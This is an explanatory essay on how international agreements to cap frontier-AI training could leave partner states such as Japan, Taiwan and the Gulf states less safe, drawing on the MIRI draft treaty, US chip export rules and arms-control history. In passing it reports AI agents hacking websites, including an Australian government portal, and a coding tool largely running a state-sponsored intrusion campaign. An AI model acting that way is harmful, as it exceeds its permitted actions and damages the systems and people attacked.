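# Regional protections for partner states in international agreements on frontier AI

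## What a frontier-AI agreement would limit, and who would write it

A regional protection is a term in an international agreement, or a commitment made alongside it, that keeps the agreement from leaving a particular region in more danger than before. The idea comes from arms control, where Japan had reason in the 1980s to fear a missile deal that covered only Europe. It matters for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) because the few states that lead in the technology may one day agree to limit it, and they would write the terms mainly with each other in mind. As of early December 2026, no publicly known international agreement placed a binding limit on frontier AI, so the evidence on how such a limit would affect other states comes from draft agreements, technical papers and current diplomacy.

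Suppose the United States and China agree to stop training AI models above a certain size. Companies in both countries own data centres full of chips that they bought for that work. Japanese officials would soon want to know how China planned to use its chips instead. China might rent them out to ordinary businesses. It might also use them to run its existing models on a far larger scale, for surveillance, cyber operations or military planning directed at its neighbours. The agreement could make the United States safer but Japan less safe. Here the United States and China are the *leading powers*, the states whose own AI development the agreement mainly limits. Japan is a *partner state*. As the ally of a leading power, it has a stake in the agreement but does not control the terms.

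### Training, inference and the chips that do both

*Compute* is the computing power used to train or run AI models, and it comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and the largest runs take more than 10²⁵ of them. A *training cap* is a legal limit on the FLOP used to train any one model. *Inference* is running a trained model. The same chips can usually do both, so a training cap alone frees hardware for inference.

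Some developers also publish a model's parameters. Anyone with enough chips can then run this *open-weight model* or train it further, and governments cannot recall the copies through a treaty.

Governments worry about what AI models can do, so they might prefer to limit capabilities directly. But nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The computing operations used in training are easier to count. The paper contains a complete draft treaty of fifteen articles, with commentary, and is specific enough to show who would gain and lose by it. The researchers wrote it for the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects artificial superintelligence,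 AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods.

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must report the run beforehand, get approval and accept monitoring. Below 10²² there is no oversight. Models that predate the agreement may receive up to 10²³ FLOP of further training. Scher and colleagues include this rule partly because many open-weight models are already in circulation. These limits are low compared with recent training runs. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵.

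Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The draft measures hardware in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip, and sixteen of them cost around $500,000 in 2025. One H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and about twice as many at 8-bit. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training that uses half of the chip's capacity, or roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, sixteen chips would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. A hidden cluster just under the size limit could therefore complete a training run in the monitored range but would struggle to reach the banned range.

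By contrast, a training run in a large data centre with 100,000 of these chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. The owner would then have to stop training that model and use the chips for other work, unless it had been granted one of the draft's exceptions for fields such as medicine.

That other work is inference, which the draft leaves largely unrestricted. Inspectors would check that chips were not being used for anything prohibited, such as large-scale training, but running existing models is allowed. Scher and colleagues justify this on the grounds that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one is not doing something dangerous. In August 2025, they also did not think that running existing models would bring superintelligence much closer. They accept that if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, an agreement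 would have to control inference too, by more invasive means.

This reasoning holds up fairly well if superintelligence is the only danger that counts. But a state next door to a leading power also faces smaller dangers, some of which existing models can already pose. The Straits Times, in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, notes that the American developer OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous bots hacked into websites, including a data portal run by the government of Australia, an American ally. A cap on new training would not have made those bots less capable. The draft also allows lighter physical inspection at sensitive sites such as military and intelligence data centres, the sites that would worry Tokyo most.

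The draft limits research as well as compute. Better algorithms have cut the FLOP needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, after three years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, and the cap would have lost most of its effect. Article VIII therefore restricts research into more efficient training of general-purpose models, into training spread over many small sites, and into better AI chips and ways of making them. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains unrestricted.

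### Two members and two vetoes

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, starting with two members, the United States and China. The Council would appoint the head of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that coordinates inspections and adjusts thresholds. It would also approve short-notice inspections, set policy and adopt amendments. Its proactive decisions would need consensus, so either member could block any of them. Other parties could recommend amendments, which the Council would not have to adopt, and could attend a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues expect that states with particular leverage over AI could join the Council later, but they set no criteria for entry and leave the matter to negotiation.

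Besides having no vote, a partner state would need American and Chinese approval for some AI training on its own territory. For example, a Japanese university that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP would need written approval under Article IV from an American inspector and a Chinese one, both physically present at the facility, and either could refuse. The university would also have to open its training code and data to the Technical Body, which would pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments. China would thus gain a veto over medium-scale AI training in Japan, without Japan gaining a veto over anything in China.

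The arrangement has some justification, because the two leading powers do not trust each other, each will insist on doing its own checks, and every additional veto makes it harder to change the rules when the technology moves. But its disadvantages fall on everyone else.

Under this plan, other states would join partly because of what they would lose by staying out. Sales of AI chips between parties carry a presumption of approval and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial, and only parties may own or operate chips in quantities that need supervision. A state that tried to develop superintelligence would face trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans, and as a last resort sabotage or military strikes on its data centres. Scher and colleagues think that a coalition including both leading powers could attract nearly all other states, which seems plausible for states that depend on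 imported chips. They also list "security" among the benefits that might encourage states to join, but no article of the agreement provides it.

None of the fifteen articles protects a region or gives a state outside the Council a claim to protection. Article III lets the Council invite selected parties to its debates and share sensitive information with them, but it gives them no vote and no right to an invitation. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could hardly sign a treaty alongside China, so a passage in the commentary suggests that it declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors, as it already does for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This would secure Taiwan's compliance, but the passage does not discuss Taiwan's own safety.

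Article XII, on the use of force, comes somewhat closer to protecting third states. A party that attacks another state's AI facilities must limit harm to civilians wherever practical, and may not use the attack as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a regime. These safeguards help a third state only once it has become the target. The Council judges whether an attack met the conditions. If that judgement needs the Council's usual consensus, a Council member that launched the attack could block a finding against itself.

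Appendix C, which sketches a hypothetical path towards the agreement, comes closer to what Tokyo would want. In the first stage, the United States and China pledge not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The pledge is not limited to each other's infrastructure, so it might cover a neighbour's. But it is a political declaration, and no article makes it binding.

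These gaps are weak evidence of what governments would refuse if a partner state pressed them. Scher and colleagues treat superintelligence as a threat to everyone wherever it arises, and on that view it hardly matters which region a data centre is in. They also present the text as an example for negotiators to work from, and say that the political will for it does not yet exist. The draft is still good evidence of how easily a treaty about a global danger can leave out regional ones.

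### What governments have agreed so far

In practice, the United States and China have agreed to much less. When President Trump received President Xi in Washington in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match almost word for word except that the White House uses Trump's term "super intelligence". Neither statement mentions a limit. EconoTimes's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the public statements also don't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The channel is bilateral, and the published wording would not oblige either side to tell a third country that an incident had affected it.

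The two presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement would matter to neighbours if it held, but it is hard to rely on. No written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. By late November, neither government had explained how it would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

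Trump's own position is unclear. ABP Live's *APEC Summit* reports that in his speech to the summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and promised not to allow it. A day later, back in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ, in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), found no further detail on what these would be or when negotiations would start. The two statements may be compatible if Trump rejects global rule-making but accepts a private understanding with Beijing. That reading would be less reassuring for partner states. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Straits Times before the summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

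The two governments have begun the kinds of steps that Appendix C of the MIRI draft places in its first two stages: declarations, hotlines and exchanges of information. Negotiation over training limits comes in the third stage.

Meanwhile, each leading power has been bringing other states into its own group. On 15 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit opened, the United States and nine other countries adopted the San Francisco Declaration, a pledge to keep sensitive AI technology and its supply chains away from hostile actors. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* lists the others as South Korea, Japan, Australia, Israel, Britain, India, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, with Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden expected to follow within days. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, a State Department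 initiative to secure AI supply chains. A source familiar with the text told the newspaper that the declaration does not single out China, though observers widely see it as building a bloc without China.

China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025 as a body to coordinate AI governance and widen access to the technology, especially for developing countries. As proposed, it would not cap compute or capability. The San Francisco Declaration sets no such caps either, because its purpose is to deny technology to adversaries, not to limit what its signatories build.

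The limits on compute that bind today are export controls, which one government imposes on others. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips to stop Chinese firms from renting them in third countries. HeadTopics, a news aggregator, reports in *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. If that is right, Washington announced a licence requirement for shipments to Singapore the day after Singapore signed the declaration.

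### Where partner states stand

Partner states would enter a negotiation from different positions. Japan and South Korea are treaty allies of the United States and neighbours of China. Both governments had hoped for more American support before the September summit, and *Trump-Xi summit leaves Japan and South Korea feeling like bargaining chips* (Roy, 2026) describes them as fearing abandonment after it. Under a two-member Executive Council, they would depend on Washington to raise their concerns, and to keep raising them after Beijing had offered something in exchange for dropping them.

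Taiwan and the Netherlands matter because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print their circuits. Scher and colleagues would require the Council's consensus for every transfer of chipmaking equipment, even between parties, so ASML would need both Chinese and American consent to ship a machine to South Korea. Taiwan's position is worse because China claims the island. At Shenzhen, Xi raised AI safety and Taiwan in the same conversation, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Trump said the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. No report suggests that the two leaders traded one subject for the other, but a government in Taipei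 would still have to consider the possibility.

The Gulf states host or hope to host data centres, which run largely on American chips. They offer land, energy and capital, but a leading power can look for those elsewhere. On 20 November Trump said that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States, though KJZZ's report of the remark gives no detail on how he would enforce this. An agreement could instead make hosts more important. Scher and colleagues mention the option of moving key AI infrastructure into third countries, where others could seize or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. The host would then be guarding infrastructure that two great powers might both have reason to attack.

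Kazakhstan borders China and Russia and belongs with them to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, but it has also sought American AI chips. An agreement sponsored by both the United States and China would suit such a state better than rival blocs, since it could join without offending either power. *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?*, published in The Business Times, argues that Washington has chosen to push its allies into line while offering them few incentives, and that countries forced to pick a side may turn to China's cheaper and more open models.

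## How a limit in one place can move the threat to another

In October 1977 Helmut Schmidt, the chancellor of West Germany, gave a lecture at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. The United States and the Soviet Union were then negotiating the second of the SALT agreements, which would give them roughly equal numbers of long-range nuclear weapons. Schmidt favoured parity, but he warned that parity between the superpowers alone would magnify the imbalances that remained in Europe. Spelled out, the reasoning runs as follows:

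1. The Soviet Union and its allies had more troops and tanks in Europe than NATO had.
2. NATO made up for this with nuclear weapons, and ultimately with the American threat to strike Soviet territory with long-range missiles.
3. An agreement on equal long-range forces would confirm that each superpower could destroy the other. The two arsenals would then cancel out, since neither government could use its own without inviting its own destruction.
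4. The outcome of a crisis in Europe would therefore depend more on the weapons that SALT left out, and there the Soviet Union was ahead.
5. So a limit on long-range weapons alone would make Western Europe less safe, unless negotiators removed the European imbalances at the same time.

In this argument, the agreement makes existing weapons more dangerous by weakening whatever offset them. This doesn't require the Soviet Union to cheat or move a single tank. Nor does it require the SS-20, a missile Moscow had begun to deploy that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. The third step is the doubtful one. Officials in Washington at first replied that American long-range forces still protected Europe, and if Soviet leaders believed that too, parity changed rather little.

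The argument applies fairly directly to AI. Scher and colleagues list giving up the American lead in AI among the drawbacks of their draft treaty. That lead gives Japan some protection as long as American models help defend Japanese networks, or as long as Beijing expects Washington to use its advantage on an ally's behalf. If the United States and China stopped at the same level of AI, China's other advantages near Japan, such as the size of its navy, would matter more. How much Japan would lose depends on the size of the American lead, which the same paper puts at only about six months over the nearest Chinese company.

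*Threat displacement* occurs when an agreement, as a side effect, moves a danger to another place, kind of weapon or actor instead of removing it. With AI, the danger could move to another country, to a use that the limit doesn't cover, or to someone the agreement doesn't bind. It could also grow out of the resources that the limit frees, or return as better algorithms get more out of the permitted computing power.

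### Chips and workloads that move abroad

Displacement from one place to another has already happened in AI, although an American export control caused it rather than an international agreement. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the restriction to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, dates this requirement to 17 November 2023 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could apparently still rent the use of one in Malaysia. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules because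 the provider does not ship anything to the customer.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand quickly fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, until Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips. Some of those chips presumably served local customers. But *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites a Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents that found at least eleven entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Chinese companies have also trained models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

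The Commerce Department issued its November rule to close this route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) is dated 15 November, and the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule on remote access to advanced chips. Anyone who sends such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that share work as a single system count as one. The requirement still applies after the chips are delivered, so a Brazilian operator that built for local customers and later switched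 to Chinese ones would need a licence for the change. Operators that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

The separate licence requirement for Singapore and four other listed countries applies even if no Chinese company will use the chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved companies. Like Singapore, the Emirates had just signed the San Francisco Declaration.

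The limit is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores 990 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750, citing TechCrunch. If training uses 40 percent of their capacity, 750 H100s would complete 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days. A Chinese company could therefore rent just under the limit in a country that is not on the list and, in less than six weeks, finish a training run large enough to be banned everywhere under the MIRI draft. The export rule is designed to slow China down, and a threshold that does this reasonably well could be far too high for a treaty meant to stop such runs altogether.

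It is too early to know whether the rule will work, and its legal basis is uncertain. BIS now says that renting out chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls that claim contestable, and WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier asked Congress for a new law to give it this power.

The episode is good evidence that computing work moves within a couple of years when a limit covers only some places. It is much weaker evidence that the move endangers the countries that receive the work. Malaysia gained data centres but then became subject to a licence requirement, and it could face import restrictions if Washington decides that it tolerates evasion. These burdens are real, but Washington imposes them, and a model trained in Malaysia is no more of a threat to Malaysians than the same model trained in Shanghai.

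An agreement that China joined would also oblige it to stop its companies from renting computing capacity abroad, which it has had good reason to allow. If China wanted to cheat, renting capacity in a country outside the agreement would be an obvious way to do it.

### Uses that the cap leaves open

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships in five navies. It limited cruisers only in size and armament, so the navies competed in building cruisers until a 1930 treaty capped total cruiser tonnage too. Similarly, a training cap that leaves inference and military use largely unrestricted, as the MIRI draft does, would encourage governments to find more uses for the models they already have.

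Attackers can already do a lot with existing models, without training their own. In November 2025 the American developer Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the developer's coding tool to attack about thirty companies and government bodies. According to Dodge and Hochberg, the tool carried out 80 to 90 percent of the campaign by itself, and about four of the intrusions succeeded.

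Displacement from training to inference remains a prediction, because no government has yet had to work under a training cap. In the closest case observed so far, a rule on goods pushed companies from buying chips to renting them as a service. The American rule may produce another example. It exempts data centres that run "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user, and the chips that do this work can often train other models too. No one knows yet whether companies will exploit the exemption.

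A limit can also create danger by freeing resources for other uses. The 1922 treaty stopped work on new battlecruisers but allowed Japan to finish the hull of the *Akagi* as an aircraft carrier, and in 1941 the ship led the attack on Pearl Harbor. Opponents of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran similarly argued that lifting sanctions would give Iran money for its allied militias in the region. In AI, a limit would mainly free chips, along with the engineers and electricity that go with them.

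The amount is easy to estimate. Take a data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and suppose that training achieves 40 percent of that speed:

- 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second
- 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours

The inputs are reasonable, since the speed is about that of an H100 at 16-bit precision and 40 percent is a typical rate for a well-run training job. Seven hours is 0.08 percent of a year, so one training run at the cap leaves more than 99.9 percent of the data centre's yearly capacity for other uses. The earlier figure of under three hours, which is based on faster 8-bit training, leads to the same conclusion.

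The cap applies to each model separately, so the owner could in principle spend the year training about 1,260 models of the largest permitted size, if inspectors approved them all. The agreement frees only the chips that had been training models above the cap. Many of the other leftover chips would have been running existing models anyway.

Suppose half of the chips, or 50,000, were used to run DeepSeek-R1. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time, and running it takes about two operations per active parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word). Even at a tenth of their rated speed, these chips could produce about 68 million tokens a second, enough for more than a million copies of the model each writing fifty tokens a second.

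The copies might answer customers' questions about their phone bills, but they might also look for weaknesses in the Japanese power grid. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would confirm that the chips were running an existing model and would have no grounds to object to either use. There is no evidence yet of how a government would divide the copies between such uses, and the division would probably differ between countries. A neighbour would be unwise to assume that all the copies would do harmless work such as customer service.

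### Those whom the agreement does not bind

When the leading powers stop, others can catch up. Scher and colleagues consider this a decisive reason to want every country to join. They estimate that if the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably reach the same level in a couple of years.

States and groups outside the agreement might not need to develop their own models, because they can download open-weight ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, estimated in July 2026 that two leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The lag could be longer or shorter in other fields. The estimate also reflects a period when both leaders and followers were still advancing. Dodge and Hochberg say that the Chinese developer DeepSeek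 almost certainly used the outputs of Western models in its training. If followers depend on leaders in this way, they would slow down once the leaders stopped. A treaty that included China would also cap the developers of the two models the institute tested.

So the lag is more useful for estimating what everyone would already have when the agreement took effect, namely published models with roughly the cyber abilities of the best models from half a year before. It doesn't help much in predicting how fast others would advance under the agreement.

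Limits on hardware would not stop people from using these models. The parameters of DeepSeek-R1 occupy around 670 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unsupervised, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. A criminal group or a small state could therefore run the model without having to declare anything. North Korea, which is unlikely to sign early, could do so from across the Sea of Japan.

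A cap could make such actors more dangerous than they are today in one respect, because it could remove the warning that developers of the most capable models can give defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, and it gave selected defenders access first. Dodge and Hochberg rightly object that this delayed the danger rather than containing it, but a delay gives defenders time to repair their software. With a lag of four to seven months, they have about that long before anyone can download a model of similar ability.

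If a cap stopped the leaders but not the followers, the interval between them would disappear. Schmidt's argument about Soviet tanks applies here to criminals and minor states. A cap that held for everyone would be better for defenders, because attackers would also stop improving once they had caught up.

Open-weight models are visibly spreading today. The prediction that a cap would shift the balance towards the people who use them depends a good deal on how many countries join.

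### A cap that goes stale

A limit on training compute also loses force without anyone evading it. If better algorithms multiply what a given amount of compute achieves by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a cap of *C* permits as much as *C* × *gᵗ* did at the start. The estimate in the MIRI draft is a factor of about three. The rate is uncertain, and AI systems that speed up AI research could raise it, so it is worth seeing what happens at six:

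| Yearly progress | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Cap needed after 3 years to keep the original effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 6× | 6 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ |

The last column is the most awkward for a treaty. At sixfold progress, negotiators who wanted to preserve the original effect would have to ban training runs above 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, while the MIRI draft currently monitors only those of at least 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100s, at the 8-bit speed that Scher and colleagues assume, could complete a run of 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in a little over three days. The ban would then extend to hardware that any mid-sized company could afford and that nobody has to declare.

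The cap also starts to become outdated before anyone signs the agreement. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took four times as much compute as the draft would allow. At threefold progress a year, closing that gap takes about fifteen months, so by the spring of 2026 a developer could probably have trained a model of similar ability within the cap. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the limit to be more capable, potentially much more so, by the time an agreement comes into effect, and they would let the thresholds change during negotiation and afterwards.

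They would also restrict research into more efficient training, and if that worked, the table would overstate the problem. Progress in algorithms has come from companies with many chips for experiments and strong commercial reasons to run them, and a treaty would take away much of both. But inspectors would find a good idea much harder to detect than a data centre, because it takes up no floor space and draws no power. Past progress in algorithms has been observed, but how much would continue under a ban is a matter of judgement. If algorithms would otherwise improve threefold a year, halving the exponent would still leave a cap that lost more than four-fifths of its effect in three years.

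Limits that go out of date are a particular problem for partner states, because they would have to ask for protection at the time of signing. If Japan secured a promise that China would not use models above a certain training size for military purposes in the region, three years later a model below that limit might do everything that had originally worried Japan. The United States and China could agree to lower the limit, but Japan could only ask them to.

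### Whether AI can be counted at all

All of this assumes that arms control is a sensible model for AI, which Dodge and Hochberg deny. Their article for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that arms control depends on counting weapons and capping their number, and that AI can't be counted this way because it is a general capability that states build out of computing power, talent and energy. The same model can write a legal brief or a phishing email without any change that an inspector could count. They also object on political grounds that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it.

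(A note at the end of the article credits an AI model, Claude, with largely writing the section that contains the counting argument, and says that its ideas emerged from one author's conversation with the model. The argument is neither better nor worse for that, but it is perhaps less of an independent expert judgement than the think tank's name suggests.)

The objection is correct about models, because nobody can verify how many copies of a model exist, or tell from a copy what its owner intends to do with it. Chips are easier to track because they are expensive and specialised, only a few companies can make the best ones, and frontier training takes thousands of them. Scher and colleagues base their whole scheme on this, proposing to find existing chips through sales records, power consumption and intelligence work, and then track new ones from the factory. Chips have the same role in their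 scheme as enriched uranium and plutonium have in nuclear agreements, a comparison others have made before.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which treat chips as the counterpart of fissile material. Hatz accepts most of the facts that critics of the analogy raise: AI has uses throughout the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies develop it, and experts disagree about its risks. But she argues that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance. If a method worked for nuclear weapons but would fail for AI, it is useful to learn why.

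Dodge and Hochberg also rely on counting chips more than they admit. They want strict controls on China's access to hardware and cloud computing, which no government can enforce without a good idea of where the chips are. They concede that the present controls leak, and mention that Singapore charged three men with deceiving suppliers about where servers were going. If such leaks are enough to make a treaty hopeless, they ought to cast some doubt on export controls too. They could reply that denying chips to China does not need China's cooperation, and that slowing a rival somewhat is worth doing even if a few shipments get through. That reply is fair, but it has no bearing on whether chips can be counted.

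Their political objection is harder to dismiss. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an interest in stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing may not yet see AI that way, and although counting makes it possible to check an agreement, it doesn't give anyone a reason to sign one.

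Even a perfect count of chips would leave most of the displacement in place. It would help a great deal against chips that move abroad. It would help less against freed capacity, since a count doesn't reveal what the chips are doing, and hardly at all against published models or better algorithms. So whether a protection from the history of arms control would work for AI depends on which thing it is supposed to limit. Four questions help to test this, and the answers differ sharply between a missile and the various parts of AI:

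| | Medium-range missile | AI chip | Training run | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can inspectors count it?** | Yes, mostly by its launchers and bases | Mostly, though smugglers move some | Only with access to the data centre | No |
| **Does its location determine whom it threatens?** | Yes, through its range | Hardly, since people can use it from abroad | No | No |
| **Can someone copy it?** | Only by building another | Only by building another | Yes, for the same compute, and for less each year | Yes, for almost nothing |
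| **How fast does a limit on it go stale?** | Over many years | Within a few years, as chips and algorithms improve | Tenfold in about two years at 3× progress, or 15 months at 6× | Slowly for the model itself, faster as its users find better tools for it |

Location is the most troublesome of the four for a state that wants protection for its own region. A missile stops threatening Tokyo if its owner withdraws it far enough, but a chip moved from Shanghai to Xinjiang threatens Tokyo as much as before, because people can use it from anywhere with a network connection. The chip's location does determine whose police can enter the building and whose government can cut off the power. A regional protection for AI would have to rely on that kind of control rather than distance.

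## What partner states can offer or withhold

The danger Japan fears comes mostly from China, so to secure a protection for Japan, American negotiators would have to obtain a promise from Beijing, which would want something in return. Washington might make that concession out of loyalty, or because the same danger would reach American bases in Japan. If those reasons aren't enough, Japan has to make refusing worse for Washington than making the concession. European allies could do this in the 1980s partly because the United States needed their territory to base its missiles. In negotiations over AI, partner states have other things to offer or withhold, above all the machines, materials and factories that produce AI chips.

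### When a threat to withhold works

Suppose Japan threatens to hold back cooperation or supplies unless the agreement includes a protection. Four quantities matter:

- *d*, the harm that Japan expects from an agreement without the protection
- *k*, what withholding would cost Japan, including any American retaliation
- *L*, what the United States would lose if Japan withheld
- *c*, what the protection would cost the United States, including whatever China wants for it

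The threat is credible if *d* > *k*, because Japan would then rather accept the losses from withholding than suffer the harm. The United States concedes if it believes the threat and *L* > *c*.

| | *d* | *k* | *L* | *c* | Is the threat credible? | Does Japan get the protection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| After the US has replaced Japan's supplies | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Yes | No |
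| If the US doubles the cost of withholding | 5 | 6 | 8 | 2 | No | No |

In the second row, Japan is in as much danger as before and is no harder to protect, but the United States would now rather lose 1 than give up 2 to protect it. In the third row, the United States still needs the supplies, and gets them by threatening Japan with something worse.

The condition *d* > *k* assumes that withholding would spare Japan the harm, for instance because the agreement could not work without Japan. If withholding had only an even chance of stopping the agreement, Japan would lose 3 to avoid an expected harm of 2.5, so its threat would not be credible. This assumption is a serious restriction, because an embargo on chip materials would hurt American companies but wouldn't necessarily stop the American president from signing a treaty with China.

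The model also leaves out each government's uncertainty about the other's payoffs. If Washington put the probability that Japan would carry out its threat at *q*, it would concede when *q* × 8 exceeded 2, or when *q* was above one in four. That helps partners with no record of defying Washington. But if Washington refuses because it wrongly expects Japan to back down, Japan loses 3 and the United States loses 8, when it would have lost 2 by granting the protection.

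The model also doesn't cover bargaining among several partners. If two countries supply the same thing, losing one harms the United States little and losing both harms it a lot, so they have to act together. If five countries each supply something indispensable, any of them can hold up production alone, but they may all ask for protections. If the United States loses 2 by protecting each country, it loses 10 by protecting all five, so it would rather accept the loss of 8.

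### Machines, factories and materials

How quickly *L* falls depends on the product. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened its controls on exports of three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The restriction was mild, but it gave South Korea a reason to depend less on Japan. The chipmakers soon found other sources for much of the hydrogen fluoride, which cleans and etches wafers, and Japanese suppliers struggled to win back the business they lost. The most advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in printing circuits, was much harder to replace.

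ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines are probably the hardest item to replace. The Dutch company spent about two decades developing them and sold fewer than fifty in 2025. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), a paper on how states might behave in an AI race, predicts that the superpowers could build domestic supply chains in "a handful of years". Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. Copying an existing machine should be faster than inventing one, and AI may speed up the engineering, but a handful of years still looks optimistic for these machines.

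A Dutch embargo would take effect slowly, because chipmakers could keep using their machines until they needed spare parts. It would also be risky for the Netherlands, because Washington could stop exports of the light source, which ASML's American subsidiary makes in San Diego. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that American export rules also cover some chipmaking equipment built abroad with American technology.

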